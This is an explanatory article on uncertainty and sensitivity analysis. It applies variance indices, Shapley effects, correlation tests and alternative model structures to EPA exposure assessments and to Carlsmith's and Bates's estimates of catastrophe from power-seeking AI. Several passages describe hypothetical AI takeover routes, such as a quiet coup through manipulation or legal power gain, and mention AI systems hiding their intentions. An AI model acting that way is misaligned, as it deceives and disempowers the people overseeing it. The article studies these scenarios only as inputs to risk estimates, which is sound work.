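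The standard deviation of premise 3 slightly more than doubles, from 0.15 to 0.35, but its squared CV rises fivefold, from 0.15 to 0.75. Variance depends on squared distances from the mean, so one wide distribution can contribute more variance than several moderately wide ones. The squared CVs of the other five premises total only about 0.29. Premise 3 is also involved in nearly all the remaining interaction, which brings its total index to 76%.

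The mean of the product stays at 5.1%, but the standard deviation rises from 3.7 to 5.9 percentage points. Disempowerment's share of the variance falls from 29% to 12% because the total variance has grown, even though the forecaster's view of disempowerment and its absolute contribution are unchanged.

The 58% therefore measures how vague the forecaster's estimate of premise 3 is compared with the estimates of the other premises. It does not mean that 58% of the risk comes from difficult alignment, or that premise 3 is the most likely to be wrong. If an equally ignorant forecaster reported a narrow distribution for premise 3, its share would be small.

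A premise's mean limits how much it can contribute to the variance. The widest possible distribution for a probability with mean m puts every draw at either 0% or 100%, and its squared CV is (1 − m) / m. That is 1.5 for a mean of 40% but 0.053 for a mean of 95%, about the same as a 65% premise has under the illustrative distributions. Even with this distribution, premise 6, whose mean is 95%, would have a first-order index of only 9%. It could have a large share only if its mean were lower. The superforecasters' median for it was 40%.

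### Dividing the gap between two groups

The indices above use invented spreads. Survey answers allow a similar calculation on real disagreement, and it is simplest with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The gap between two products then splits exactly into one part per step, with no interactions left over:

```
share of a step = ln(step in group B / step in group A)
                  / ln(product in group B / product in group A)
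```

In Bates's survey for *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, the product of the averages is 18.7% for all 42 respondents and 29.6% for the 14 self-described experts.

| Step | Experts' average divided by everyone's | Share of the log gap |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives | 0.98 | −5% |
| Alignment difficulty | 1.04 | 8% |
| Nobody deliberately tasks AGI with catastrophe | 1.11 | 23% |
| High-impact inputs | 1.01 | 2% |
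| Power grows to permanent disempowerment | 1.33 | 62% |
| Existential catastrophe | 1.04 | 10% |

The disempowerment step accounts for 62% of the gap. The share for incentives is negative because the experts' average on that step was lower than the full group's, which narrowed the gap. The full group of 42 includes the experts, which makes the two groups look more alike than they are. Comparing the experts with only the other 28 respondents raises the share for disempowerment slightly, to 64%, if everyone answered every question.

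On the ordinary percentage scale, the share of the gap attributed to an input depends on which group's product the analyst starts from. Putting the experts' answer on disempowerment into everyone's product closes 57% of the gap, while putting everyone's answer into the experts' product closes 68%. The log share falls between these two figures and is the same in both directions.

Bates also looked for the steps that best separate simulated risks below 3% from those above 35%. In the essay's main text, Bates concludes that the most informative questions are whether people deliberately task AI with catastrophic actions and whether its power grows to the point of disempowerment, and recommends concentrating on the second. In the summary, however, Bates names the chance that alignment turns out to be easy as the best early sign. The 8% share for alignment difficulty doesn't show which answer is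 right, because two groups can have similar averages on a step while individuals within each group disagree widely.

### Dividing disagreement among Carlsmith's reviewers

The reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave individual answers, so an analyst can divide the variance across people. For each step:

```
share = Cov(ln step, ln product) / Var(ln product)
```

Cov is the covariance, the average product of two quantities' differences from their means. It is positive if reviewers who gave a high answer on the step also tended to have a high product. The shares add up to 100% whether or not answers on different steps are related. A share can be negative if answers on a step tend to offset the rest of the product.

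Nine of the twelve reviewers answered all six premises. The table uses the products of their answers, not the overall probabilities they stated.

| Premise | Nine reviewers | Without Thorstad |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | 1% | 20% |
| 2. Incentives | 9% | 2% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 48% | 25% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 6% | 17% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 36% | 25% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 0% | 11% |

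When all nine people are included, alignment difficulty and disempowerment account for 84% of the variance. Most of that comes from Thorstad, who gave them 0.1% and 0.5%. Without him, the two premises account for half, and timelines is not far behind. The wide disagreement over these two premises is therefore largely between Thorstad and the other eight, who differ among themselves in more varied ways.

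The order of the top two inputs is also fragile. If Thorstad had answered 1% instead of 0.1% on alignment difficulty, that input's share of the variance would fall to 37%, and disempowerment would lead with 43%. Few people can tell a probability of 0.1% from one of 1% by introspection, so a ranking that depends on the difference is not very reliable.

Some reviewers also doubted the probabilities they got by multiplying their own answers. In a comment on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Garfinkel wrote that he was surprised his answers implied 0.4%, and that he would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent. He thought the number of steps might have biased the result downward. If so, the decomposition partly measures how people respond to a long list of questions.

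If the reviewers' answers on different premises had been uncorrelated, the variance of the log product would have been 43% of its actual value. The other 57% arises because reviewers who gave low answers on one premise tended to give low answers on others. Correlations still account for about half the variance when Thorstad is excluded. Bates's method draws each step from a different respondent, so it would discard the part of the variance that comes from these correlations.

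### Why the scale matters

An input's share of the variance can differ between the log scale and the ordinary scale because the log scale gives far more weight to very low results. A fall from 1% to 0.01% is as large on the log scale as a rise from 1% to 100%, but on the ordinary scale the fall is 0.99 percentage points and the rise is 99.

In the six-premise model with the original illustrative distributions, the choice between the log and ordinary scales matters little. Alignment difficulty accounts for 35% of the variance of the log of the result and has a first-order index of 29% on the ordinary scale. But when premise 3 has a wide distribution, its share of the variance reaches 94% on the log scale, compared with 58% on the ordinary scale, because many of its draws are close to zero.

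The choice of scale can also change which reviewer contributes most to the variance. Thorstad's squared distance from the mean makes up 77% of the nine reviewers' total on the log scale but only 7% on the ordinary scale. Kokotajlo's makes up 55% on the ordinary scale, because his answers multiply to 44%, compared with an average product of 11%.

The ordinary scale suits a reader who wants to know which inputs move the probability of catastrophe by the most percentage points. The log scale is better for explaining why people's estimates differ by factors of a thousand or more, but an answer of 0% has no logarithm. Bates replaces such answers with 1%, which gives them less weight than a smaller number would. EPA suggests transforming inputs, for example with logarithms, to handle nonlinear relationships. An analyst who does this should report that the shares of variance no longer refer to the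 original risk.

### Dependent inputs

When inputs depend on each other, the first-order and total indices lose their simple meaning because the variance no longer divides uniquely into main effects and interactions. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) cautions that analysts can still calculate Sobol' indices in this case but can't interpret them as percentages of variance explained.

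In the last section's example, the logs of premises 5 (disempowerment) and 6 (catastrophe) have a correlation of 0.8, and for simplicity all the logs are normal. Learning the value of one premise therefore also gives information about the other, and this shared information is counted in both first-order indices. On the log scale, the index is 41% for disempowerment and 30% for catastrophe, and the indices for all six premises add up to about 130%.

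Shapley effects avoid this double counting. In 2014, Owen adapted them to variance from a game theory method for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. If the inputs are learned one at a time, the share of the output's variance that each new input explains depends on the order. An input's Shapley effect is the average of that share over every possible order. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) lists two main advantages of Shapley effects, which are that they can't be negative and that they add up to 100% even when inputs are dependent.

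*Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) shows that, when inputs are independent, each input's Shapley effect is its first-order index plus an equal share of every interaction involving it. With the original illustrative distributions, the Shapley effects on the ordinary scale are 34% for each premise at 40%, 13% for each at 65%, 6% for the one at 80%, and 1% for the one at 95%.

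With the correlation of 0.8, three methods give premise 6 very different shares of the log variance.

| Method | Share for premise 6 |
|---|---|
| First-order index | 30% |
| Shapley effect | 15% |
| Covariance share | 6% |

Premise 6's own variance is only about 1% of the total. Its covariance share, the formula used for the reviewers, adds its covariance with each of the other premises. Its Shapley effect is higher than its covariance share because it also counts the information that premise 6 gives about premise 5.

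An input can therefore have a Shapley effect without affecting the result. If the analyst deleted premise 6 from the product but kept the forecaster's answers to it in the analysis, its Shapley effect would still be about 11%, only because those answers help to predict premise 5. Researchers have developed newer indices to address limitations of Shapley effects, but an analyst can also report several indices together. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) compares Shapley effects with one such set, in which some indices include the information an input shares with the others and some exclude it. Premise 6 would have a large index with the shared information and a very small one without it.

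## How much depends on the chosen distributions and on dependence between inputs?

Every share of variance in the last section was calculated from input distributions that an analyst chose, often from limited data. The analyst usually also assumed that the inputs vary independently. EPA wants analysts to test both choices by changing the assumption, rerunning the model, and checking whether the result that matters for the decision changes.

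### Swapping one distribution for another

To test how much a distribution's shape matters, the analyst lists the distributions consistent with what is known about an important input, runs the model once with each, and compares the results at the percentile used for the decision. The questions EPA suggests for drawing up the list include whether a physical or biological mechanism implies a particular family of distributions, what the input's bounds are, and whether the distribution is skewed and in which direction.

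Data often can't determine which distribution to use. EPA warns that goodness-of-fit tests, which check how closely a distribution matches a sample, are better at rejecting poor fits than at identifying good ones. With a small sample, two quite different distributions may both pass. The analyst also usually knows least about the ends of a distribution, where the candidates differ most.

In the hazard index example, tap water intake has a lognormal distribution with a mean of 1.3 liters a day and a standard deviation of 0.75. A gamma distribution, which is also skewed to the right and never falls below zero, can have the same mean and standard deviation. The table compares the two, first for intake alone and then for intake multiplied by the fraction absorbed, which accounts for most of the spread in the index. All values are in liters a day.

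| Percentile | Intake, lognormal | Intake, gamma | Intake × fraction absorbed, lognormal | Intake × fraction absorbed, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 2.7 | 2.7 | 1.33 | 1.35 |
| 99th | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.06 | 2.00 |
| 99.9th | 5.9 | 4.9 | 3.3 | 2.9 |

The swap changes the product's 95th percentile by about 2%, which is within the random noise between two runs, but it lowers the 99.9th percentile by 11%. An assessor can therefore report that the choice of distribution makes little difference if the decision rests on the 95th percentile, but not if it concerns the most exposed worker in a thousand.

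### The Hudson River assessment

EPA ran a large test of this kind for the Upper Hudson River in New York, where PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, had contaminated the fish. EPA's *Revised Human Health Risk Assessment* (2000) describes a Monte Carlo analysis for people who eat fish they catch there. EPA had first planned a two-dimensional analysis but dropped it because the agency had too little information to put probability distributions on the uncertainty in several important inputs.

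EPA chose alternative assumptions for the important inputs and ran the model for each of the 72 combinations, simulating 10,000 anglers per run. For each percentile of exposure, EPA reported the range of results across the runs, without saying how probable any part of the range was.

A single run would not have been enough, because fish consumption varies widely among anglers and the amount of PCB lost in cooking is uncertain. In a 1991 survey of over 1,000 New York anglers, median consumption of self-caught fish was 4.0 grams a day (about 6 half-pound meals a year), and the 90th percentile was 31.9 grams (about 51 meals). Twelve studies of cooking found PCB losses from zero to 74%, mostly between 10% and 40%, and EPA could not determine why the results differed. Assuming a 40% loss instead of none lowers the dose by 40%, while using the 90th percentile of consumption instead of the median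 raises it eightfold.

EPA used the runs mainly to check its high-end point estimates, and concluded that these fell above the 90th percentile of risk, as intended. When a revised model later changed the predicted PCB concentrations in fish by up to a factor of two, EPA did not repeat the simulation because it judged that the overall conclusions would not change substantially.

Combining alternative distributions, instead of swapping one at a time, shows what happens when several unfavorable assumptions hold together. But the highest and lowest results depend on which alternatives the analyst thought to include, and the number of runs grows quickly. Three candidate distributions for each of Carlsmith's six premises would require 729 runs.

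### The same test on the six premises

If the draws in the six-premise model are independent and the six means stay the same, the mean probability of catastrophe remains 5.1% whatever the shapes of the distributions. If the standard deviations also stay the same, so do the standard deviation of the product and all the first-order and total indices, because their formulas contain only means and CVs. The percentiles of the product can still change with the shapes of the distributions.

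The distributions in the next table get wider from row to row. In the last row, the extreme case, every premise is already settled as true or false, but the forecaster doesn't know which. Each draw therefore sets alignment difficulty at 100% with a probability of 40% and at 0% otherwise, and treats the other premises the same way.

| Distribution for each premise | Mean | Median | Draws below 3% |
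|---|---|---|---|
| Single number | 5.1% | 5.1% | 0% |
| Beta, alpha + beta = 9 | 5.1% | 4.2% | 33% |
| Beta, alpha + beta = 1 | 5.1% | 0.5% | 71% |
| Settled, but unknown | 5.1% | 0% | 95% |

In the last row, each draw is 100% if all six premises are true, which happens 5.1% of the time, and zero otherwise. The median is therefore zero, even though the forecaster's probability of catastrophe hasn't changed. The median and the proportion of draws below 3% mostly reflect how far the forecaster thinks further knowledge could move the estimate. Someone who reports only the median can make the risk look ten times smaller by expressing more uncertainty.

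### Where Bates's 1.6% comes from

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates claimed that the best estimate of the risk from out-of-control AGI, assuming someone invents AGI, is about 1.6%, and that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. Both claims depend on this effect, and both come from the survey of 42 people whose average answers multiply to 18.7%.

The method comes from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018). The huge number of stars suggests that other civilizations should be common, but we have seen no sign of them. This apparent conflict is the Fermi paradox. Estimates of the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy usually come from the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, including the rate of star formation and the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins. Most authors enter a single best guess for each factor.

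Replacing uncertain factors with their averages can mislead, as a toy example shows. Suppose the probability that a civilization arises at a given star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Setting each factor to its average of 0.1 gives a probability of one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, the expected number of civilizations is then 100, and the probability that there are none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. When Sandberg and colleagues drew the nine factors at random instead, the galaxy was empty 21% of the time.

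They then applied the idea to published estimates of the factors in the Drake equation. For each factor, they picked one published value at random, without keeping any one author's values together, and then multiplied the picks. They repeated this many times to get a distribution of what they call synthetic point estimates. The mean was 53 million civilizations and the median was 100, but 30% of the estimates were below one.

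Bates did the same with the survey answers in 5,000 runs. Just over half of the results were below 3%, including about 38% that fell in the lowest-risk category. Around 5% of the results were 50% or higher.

Bates explains the many low results by pointing out that high and low draws don't cancel in a product. Four draws of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and even a draw of 100% on the remaining step can't raise that. This explains well why a typical run gives a low result, but it doesn't support Bates's conclusion that people who multiply their averages overestimate the risk. When the draws are independent, the rare high results exactly offset the many low ones, so multiplying the averages gives the average risk.

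The analogy with the Fermi paradox also fails here. In the toy example, random draws leave the average number of civilizations at 100 but change the probability of an empty galaxy, because that probability is a highly nonlinear function of the expected number, N. It is approximately e^(−N), which is negligible when N is 100 and close to 1 when N is 0.01. In the AI model, the product of the steps is already the probability of the event in question, so no such nonlinear function is applied to it.

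### Which average to act on

The figure of 1.6% is not an ordinary average of the 5,000 results. Bates converted each probability p to odds, took the geometric mean, and converted the answer back to a probability:

```
odds = p / (1 − p)

pooled odds = exp( average of ln(odds) )

pooled probability = pooled odds / (1 + pooled odds)
```

When two estimates are 10% and 50%, the method gives 25%, close to their ordinary average of 30%. When they are 0.01% and 10%, it gives 0.3%, compared with an ordinary average of 5%. Very low estimates therefore affect the result much more than they affect an ordinary average.

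Critics object that decisions should be based on the arithmetic mean. If each run represents a way the world might be, the overall probability of catastrophe is the average risk across the runs. If 5% of these possible worlds have a risk of at least 50%, as in Bates's results, those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5% to the overall probability, which is already more than 1.6%.

The six-premise model raises the same difficulty. With the illustrative distributions, the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of about 4.0%. It falls to about 0.3% when alpha + beta = 1, although the mean probability is 5.1% in both cases. A forecaster who used the geometric mean would accept much worse odds when betting against catastrophe only because the six probabilities were less certain.

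Defenders of the geometric mean of odds reply that it suits a different task, combining the forecasts of several people who are about equally well informed. If new evidence doubles everyone's odds, the pooled odds also double, just as a single consistent person's would. The arithmetic mean of probabilities lacks this property. Defenders also cite tests on past forecasting questions in which the geometric mean of odds did better than the arithmetic mean.

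The reply is reasonable for 42 people answering one question, but most of the 5,000 results are not forecasts that anyone made. Bates treats them as possible worlds to claim that the risk is probably below 3%, then pools them like forecasts to get 1.6%. The arithmetic mean applies if they are possible worlds, and if the aim is to pool forecasts, it makes more sense to start from what the respondents said.

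The result also depends heavily on what the analyst averages. The survey's average for each step is a geometric mean of odds, so answers very close to 100% pull it up.

| What the analyst averages | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to each step, then multiplies the averages | 18.7% | 9.7% |
| Each respondent's own product | 2.3% | 17.3% |
| The 5,000 mixed products | 1.6% | 9.7% |
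| Direct answers about the whole event | 23.2% | – |

Taking uncertainty into account therefore does not by itself explain the fall from 18.7% to 1.6%. With arithmetic means throughout, the simulation gives the same 9.7% as multiplying the averages, as expected. The reply above offers little support for any figure below 2.3%, and the same people's direct answers, pooled in the same way, give a figure ten times higher than that.

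The claim that the risk is probably below 3% holds whichever mean is used, but not when Bates used only the 14 self-described experts, since between 35% and 40% of those results were below 3%. When Bates instead removed the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%. EPA's advice to examine the ends of the input distributions is especially relevant here, because a few people's very low answers determine much of the result.

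Bates acknowledges some of this, noting that the ordinary mean and the median are both higher than 1.6% and asking readers to focus on the distribution.

### Rerunning with correlated inputs

EPA's second test applies when inputs may depend on each other but no data show how strongly. The analyst assumes a range of correlations, reruns the model with each, and reports how the result changes. In the hazard index example, heavier workers probably drink more, but EPA drew body weight and water intake independently.

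If water intake and body weight are both lognormal, a correlation of 0.3 between their logarithms lowers the 95th percentile of intake per kilogram by about 8%, and a correlation of 0.5 lowers it by about 13%. This happens because the equation divides intake by body weight, so the two partly offset each other when they rise together. The effect on the whole index would be smaller, because the fraction absorbed adds a lot of variation that this correlation doesn't affect. Still, the assumption of independence may matter more at the 95th percentile than the choice between lognormal and gamma.

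Inputs that multiply each other have the opposite effect. If X and Y are two premises with correlation ρ and the other premises are independent of both:

```
E(X × Y) = E(X) × E(Y) × (1 + ρ × CV_X × CV_Y)
```

The mean of the whole product changes by the same factor. Alignment difficulty and disempowerment, premises 3 and 5, are the obvious pair to test, because discovering that AI systems are good at hiding their intentions, for example, could make both more likely. The table shows the mean probability of catastrophe, first with the illustrative distributions and then with wide distributions for these two premises.

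| Correlation between premises 3 and 5 | alpha + beta = 9 | alpha + beta = 1 for both |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| 0 | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 7.1% |
| 0.8 | 5.8% | 8.2% |

Correlation matters much more when the distributions are wide, because the formula multiplies it by both coefficients of variation. With narrow distributions, even a correlation of 0.8 changes the mean by less than one percentage point. With the illustrative distributions, a correlation of 0.5 raises the 95th percentile from about 12% to about 14%, roughly twice the proportional increase in the mean.

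Correlating only two premises may also understate the problem. If all six had pairwise correlations of 0.5, perhaps because the forecaster is generally too optimistic or too pessimistic about AI, the mean would rise to roughly 7.5% even with the illustrative distributions. Some links could work in the other direction. For example, early accidents could be evidence that systems are dangerous but also prompt people to prepare.

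### Correlation and conditional probability

Carlsmith's probabilities are already conditional, so an analyst who adds correlation between them could count the same dependence twice. Whether that happens depends on what the forecaster meant by a 40% probability of disempowerment.

Suppose 40% is the average of all the probabilities the forecaster considers possible for premise 5, before assuming that alignment is difficult. If the two premises have wide distributions and a correlation of 0.5, learning that premise 3 is true should raise the forecaster's probability for premise 5, because it makes worlds where both probabilities are high more likely. By the formula, the probability that both premises hold is 0.40 × 0.40 × 1.375 = 22%, and dividing this by the 40% for premise 3 gives 55%. A consistent forecaster would therefore answer Carlsmith's question with 55%, not 40%. With the narrow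 distributions, the answer would be 43%.

If the forecaster instead imagined a world in which the earlier premises were true, considered everything this would reveal about AI systems, and settled on 40%, then the 40% already includes the link. The product of 5.1% is correct, and an analyst who adds a correlation should also lower the mean of the distribution for premise 5.

Forecasters probably do some of this updating but not all of it. They can fairly easily remember that strong incentives make deployment more likely, but it is much harder to work out what the truth of premise 3 would imply about their own errors on premise 5. The correlation test shows how much the estimate could change if the updating was incomplete. An analyst can check whether it was by asking the forecaster how the answer on premise 5 would change if alignment proved difficult.

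### What mixing respondents removes

Bates's method ignores correlations between one person's answers, which can lower the average estimate substantially. For example, if one forecaster gives each of six steps a 20% probability and another gives each step 90%, the products of their own answers are 0.006% and 53%, with an average of 27%. If a computer instead picks one of the two forecasters' answers at random for each step, the average product is only 2.8%, because most runs contain several of the low answers.

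Bates accepted that correlated answers were a weakness of the method and, when critics pressed the point, tested their effect on the survey results. Multiplying each respondent's own answers together gave an arithmetic mean of 17.3%, compared with 9.7% when answers were mixed across respondents. The comparison is not exact because some respondents left questions blank, but most of the difference probably comes from dependence between answers. The difference looks smaller on the geometric mean, which Bates preferred, at 2.3% compared with 1.6%.

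An analyst can keep the dependence between inputs by using all of one respondent's answers in each run. This limits the simulation to 42 different results, which is probably why mixing answers from different respondents is tempting. A compromise would be to pick a respondent at random for each run and vary that person's answers slightly, which gives more distinct results without combining answers from people with very different views.

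## How much depends on the structure of the model?

All the correlations and variance shares so far take the model's equation as given. The equation is the same in every draw, so, like an input fixed at a single value, it adds nothing to the spread of the output and scores zero. A good statistical fit doesn't show that the structure is right either. A regression on the logs of Carlsmith's six premises accounts for 100% of the variance of the log of their product, and would still do so if the premises left out the most likely route to catastrophe. To learn how much the structure matters, an analyst has to change it and run the model again.

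### Running a different model

The hazard index example shows why EPA wants assessors to compare alternative models in the tails of the output distribution as well as in the middle. If the chemical also evaporates into the workplace air, and breathing it adds 0.2 to every worker's index, the median rises by about 60%, from 0.33 to 0.53, while the 95th percentile rises by less than 20%, from 1.09 to 1.29. The share of workers above the benchmark of 1 rises from about 6.5% to about 11.5%. But all the correlations and variance shares stay the same, because adding a constant to all the results doesn't change their order or spread.

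In the Hudson River assessment, revising the model changed the predicted PCB concentrations by up to a factor of two. Fish consumption differs more, by a factor of eight between the median angler and the 90th percentile, but an error in the concentrations would affect the estimated exposure of everyone who eats the fish.

EPA's definition of model uncertainty includes necessary simplifications, wrong equations, the use of a model for a purpose it doesn't suit, and stand-in variables that don't represent the real ones. EPA accepts that no analyst can quantify all of these. It asks analysts to state clearly which uncertainties they represent and which they leave out, and allows a qualitative ranking where there are no data. By that standard, an estimate of AI catastrophe should list the routes to catastrophe it omits, even if nobody can attach a probability to them.

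### Several routes to catastrophe

Carlsmith's model is what the Effective Altruism Forum topic page *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls conjunctive. The catastrophe happens only if all of several conditions hold, so it can't be more probable than the least probable condition. In a disjunctive model, any one of several conditions is enough, so the catastrophe is at least as probable as the most probable one.

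Several writers think AI risk is disjunctive. Sotala, in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, describes different ways in which an AI might become dangerously capable, gain autonomy or turn against people, in scenarios with one AI or many. Dai and Kokotajlo, in *The Main Sources of AI Risk* (2019), keep a running list of sources of risk, partly to emphasize the same point. If there were three independent routes, each as likely as Carlsmith's chain, the total would be:

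```
P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − 0.0514)³ = 0.146
```

That is almost three times his 5.1%. But the routes would not be independent. All of them require that people build very capable AI systems, for example, and most require that those systems are hard to align. The total depends on how much their requirements overlap.

| Relation between three routes of 5.1% each | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
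| All happen together or not at all | 5.1% |
| They share premises 1 to 3 and are otherwise independent | 11.9% |
| Fully independent | 14.6% |
| No two can happen together | 15.4% |

Dai and Kokotajlo acknowledge that some items on their list are subcategories or causes of others, so nobody can simply count the items and add up their probabilities.

A second reply is that Carlsmith's premises are already broad. Premise 5 doesn't specify how AI systems take power, so it covers persuasion, hacking and many other methods, and anyone who adds hacking as a separate route counts it twice. A route is new only if it makes one of the six premises unnecessary. Participants in a workshop on Modelling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR), a project that built an interactive version of Carlsmith's model, identified a possible example. One premise requires a trillion dollars of damage, which they thought was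 not a natural stage in some kinds of takeover, such as a quiet coup through manipulation and economic pressure, or AI systems gaining power legally.

A small change to the model can include such cases. Suppose that when premise 4 fails (a 35% probability, by Carlsmith's estimate), there is still a 10% chance of a takeover without large-scale damage beforehand. The total rises from 5.1% to 5.8%. The increase is close to the percentage point or two that Carlsmith allows for catastrophes that don't fit his premises. Raising the total from 5% to 15% would take many overlooked routes of this size.

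Adding routes also makes the sensitivity ratios unequal. In the version with shared premises, the first three premises each still have a ratio of 1, but a step that belongs to only one route has a ratio of about 0.24, because the other two routes can still lead to catastrophe if that step doesn't happen. Reducing the risk on a single route therefore lowers the total risk by less than the six-premise model implies.

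Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks many separate things have to go right for humanity to survive, and puts the probability of disaster within our lifetimes above 90%. If survival required six independent successes, each with a probability of 80%, its probability would be 26% and that of catastrophe 74%. Rewording Carlsmith's premises as their opposites would not produce this result, since the same probabilities would still give 5.1%. The disagreement is about which events are sufficient for catastrophe. Soares thinks a single failure would be enough, whereas Carlsmith's model requires every premise to be true.

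Soares's structure is open to the same criticism about dependence, and he accepts it. He expects success on one problem to be evidence of success on the others, because all of them depend on how competent humanity is. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity is competent enough to have a 95% chance at each of six problems, and otherwise it has a 40% chance at each. The probability of survival is then 7.7%, whereas multiplying the six average chances gives 0.9%. Others object that people survived earlier dangers by muddling through, and that a list of necessary successes leaves no room for this.

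### Splitting one step into two

Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, coined the name "multiple stage fallacy" for a way of making almost any event look improbable. Someone lists many stages leading to the event, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies the probabilities. The product is too low if the person estimates each stage without assuming that the earlier ones have happened, avoids probabilities near 100%, or overlooks ways of skipping a stage.

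Splitting a step should not change the result. If a 40% step becomes two steps, their conditional probabilities should multiply to 40%, as two steps of about 63% do. But forecasters judge the new steps afresh. If they give each one 75%, the product is 56% and the probability of catastrophe rises from 5.1% to 7.2%. If they give each one 50%, the probability of catastrophe falls to 3.2%. Splitting can therefore raise or lower the estimate, and whether it usually lowers it, as Yudkowsky claims, is an empirical question.

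The answers to Carlsmith's questions mostly agree with him. Kokotajlo, Garfinkel and the superforecasters all gave or expected a higher overall probability than their separate answers implied, and so did Bates's survey respondents. Small errors would be enough to cause this. If people underestimate every step by the same proportion, the error compounds:

```
product / direct answer = (1 − error per step)^6

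Bates's 42 respondents:  18.7 / 23.2 = 0.81  →  error of about 4% per step
Garfinkel:               0.4 / 2     = 0.20  →  error of about 24% per step
```

This calculation assumes that the direct answer is right, which nobody has shown. Breaking a story into steps can also correct an error, by reminding people of all the points where it could fail. A gap between the two answers shows that at least one of them is wrong, but not which.

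A practical test is to ask the same forecaster the question at different levels of detail. The MTAIR team suggested a shorter, three-step version of Carlsmith's argument: when people will develop such systems, whether alignment is difficult, and whether a misaligned system takes over. Their workshop participants wanted to split premise 3 instead, separating the chance that someone builds a misaligned system from the difficulty of building an aligned one. If a forecaster's total changes a lot between the two versions, the choice of steps matters as much as the judgments about them.

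### Adding time

Carlsmith's model has a deadline of 2070 but doesn't represent when events happen before then. In a follow-up to *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates argued that this leaves out a race between the catastrophe Carlsmith describes and events that would prevent it. Researchers might solve alignment first, or another disaster might happen first.

In Bates's new model, the outcome depends on which of three events happens first. One is a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI, which passes through steps like Carlsmith's, each of which takes time. Another is a complete solution to alignment. The third is some other disaster, such as a pandemic, a permanent totalitarian government, or people deliberately using AI to cause a catastrophe. In every run, the computer picks dates from the answers to Bates's 2022 survey. Bates kept the probabilities of the steps at their averages so that any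 change in the result would come from the new structure.

The risk from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7% because the dates were spread out. The survey's median date for catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, and its median date for solving alignment was 2060, so catastrophe would always come first in a model that used only medians. But about a fifth of respondents expected alignment to be solved first, and drawing the dates at random produces that order some of the time.

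Moving the invention of AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk, because researchers had longer to work on alignment. The six-premise model can't represent this effect, because in it a later date would only make premise 1 less likely to come true before the deadline.

How much to trust the reduction depends on what the respondents had in mind. Someone asked how likely AI is to disempower humanity probably considers whether researchers will solve alignment in time. If so, their answer already accounts for the race, and modelling it again counts the chance of solving alignment twice. Bates also treats alignment as a single event that removes the risk completely, and acknowledges that this is probably unrealistic. Some of the lost probability went to the other disasters, so humanity's overall prospects improved by less than the headline figures suggest.

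### General skepticism and the MTAIR model

Some people can't find a specific flaw in the argument for AI catastrophe but still doubt it, because long abstract arguments about the future have often turned out wrong in ways nobody foresaw. In one forecasting tournament, superforecasters agreed with AI specialists on many predictions about AI progress, yet the two groups still disagreed about the risk after discussing it. No input in the six-premise model represents a doubt of this kind, but an analyst can add it with a weight w:

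```
P = w × P(from the model) + (1 − w) × P(from general considerations)
```

If a forecaster gives the six-premise model half the weight and thinks general considerations alone would justify a risk of 0.1%, the combined estimate falls from 5.1% to 2.6%. Even if the model gets a tenth of the weight, the estimate is still about 0.6%.

However, someone who doubts an argument must still decide what to believe instead. Someone who distrusts Carlsmith's steps might note that humans displaced less intelligent species and conclude that the risk is higher. The forecaster may also have already lowered the six answers because the argument seemed speculative, in which case applying the weight would count that doubt twice.

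The MTAIR team released its version of the model in 2023, in the visual modeling program Analytica. Users set the six probabilities with sliders or select the answers of Carlsmith's reviewers. They can also replace each answer with a distribution whose width matches the spread among the reviewers. A separate part of the model contains two outside views, which are judgments based on comparisons with other cases instead of on the steps. For each outside view, users enter a number from 0, if they think it implies no risk, to 1, if they think it implies certain catastrophe. The team discusses five such comparisons, including the records of past predictions of human extinction and of forecasts about transformative technologies.

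Users then assign weights between Carlsmith's model and the outside views, among the reviewers, and between the two outside views. The workshop participants recommended giving Carlsmith's model the same weight as the two outside views combined.

This makes general skepticism explicit, so others can argue with it. But the weights can easily become the most influential inputs. Suppose a user enters 30% for an outside view based on displaced species and 0.5% for one based on failed predictions of doom, and combines everything by simple weighted averages. With equal weights at each level, the total is 10.2%. If the user drops the first outside view and gives its weight to the second, the total falls to 2.8%, even though none of Carlsmith's six probabilities has changed.

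The model also contains only one detailed account of how a catastrophe might happen, Carlsmith's chain. The team considered adding a second chain, in which survival needs several successes, but had not built it. The outside views enter the model as single numbers, so an analyst can't test which of their assumptions matter.

### Averaging structures or reporting them separately

The next table uses Carlsmith's probabilities as far as possible and changes only the structure of the model. The row for time applies the proportional reduction from Bates's model, so it is especially rough.

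| Structure | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Half the weight on a skeptical view of 0.1% | 2.6% |
| Race against alignment and other disasters | 3.5% |
| Original six premises | 5.1% |
| Takeover possible without large-scale damage first | 5.8% |
| One 40% step split into two judged at 75% | 7.2% |
| Three routes that share premises 1 to 3 | 11.9% |
| Three independent routes | 14.6% |

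The highest result is between five and six times the lowest. Moving all six probabilities up or down by ten percentage points gave a similar spread, from 1.6% to 12.7%. Structure therefore matters about as much here as moderate uncertainty in all the inputs, and far less than the disagreement among Carlsmith's reviewers. The range would be much wider if it included Soares's structure, but that structure needs a different set of probabilities.

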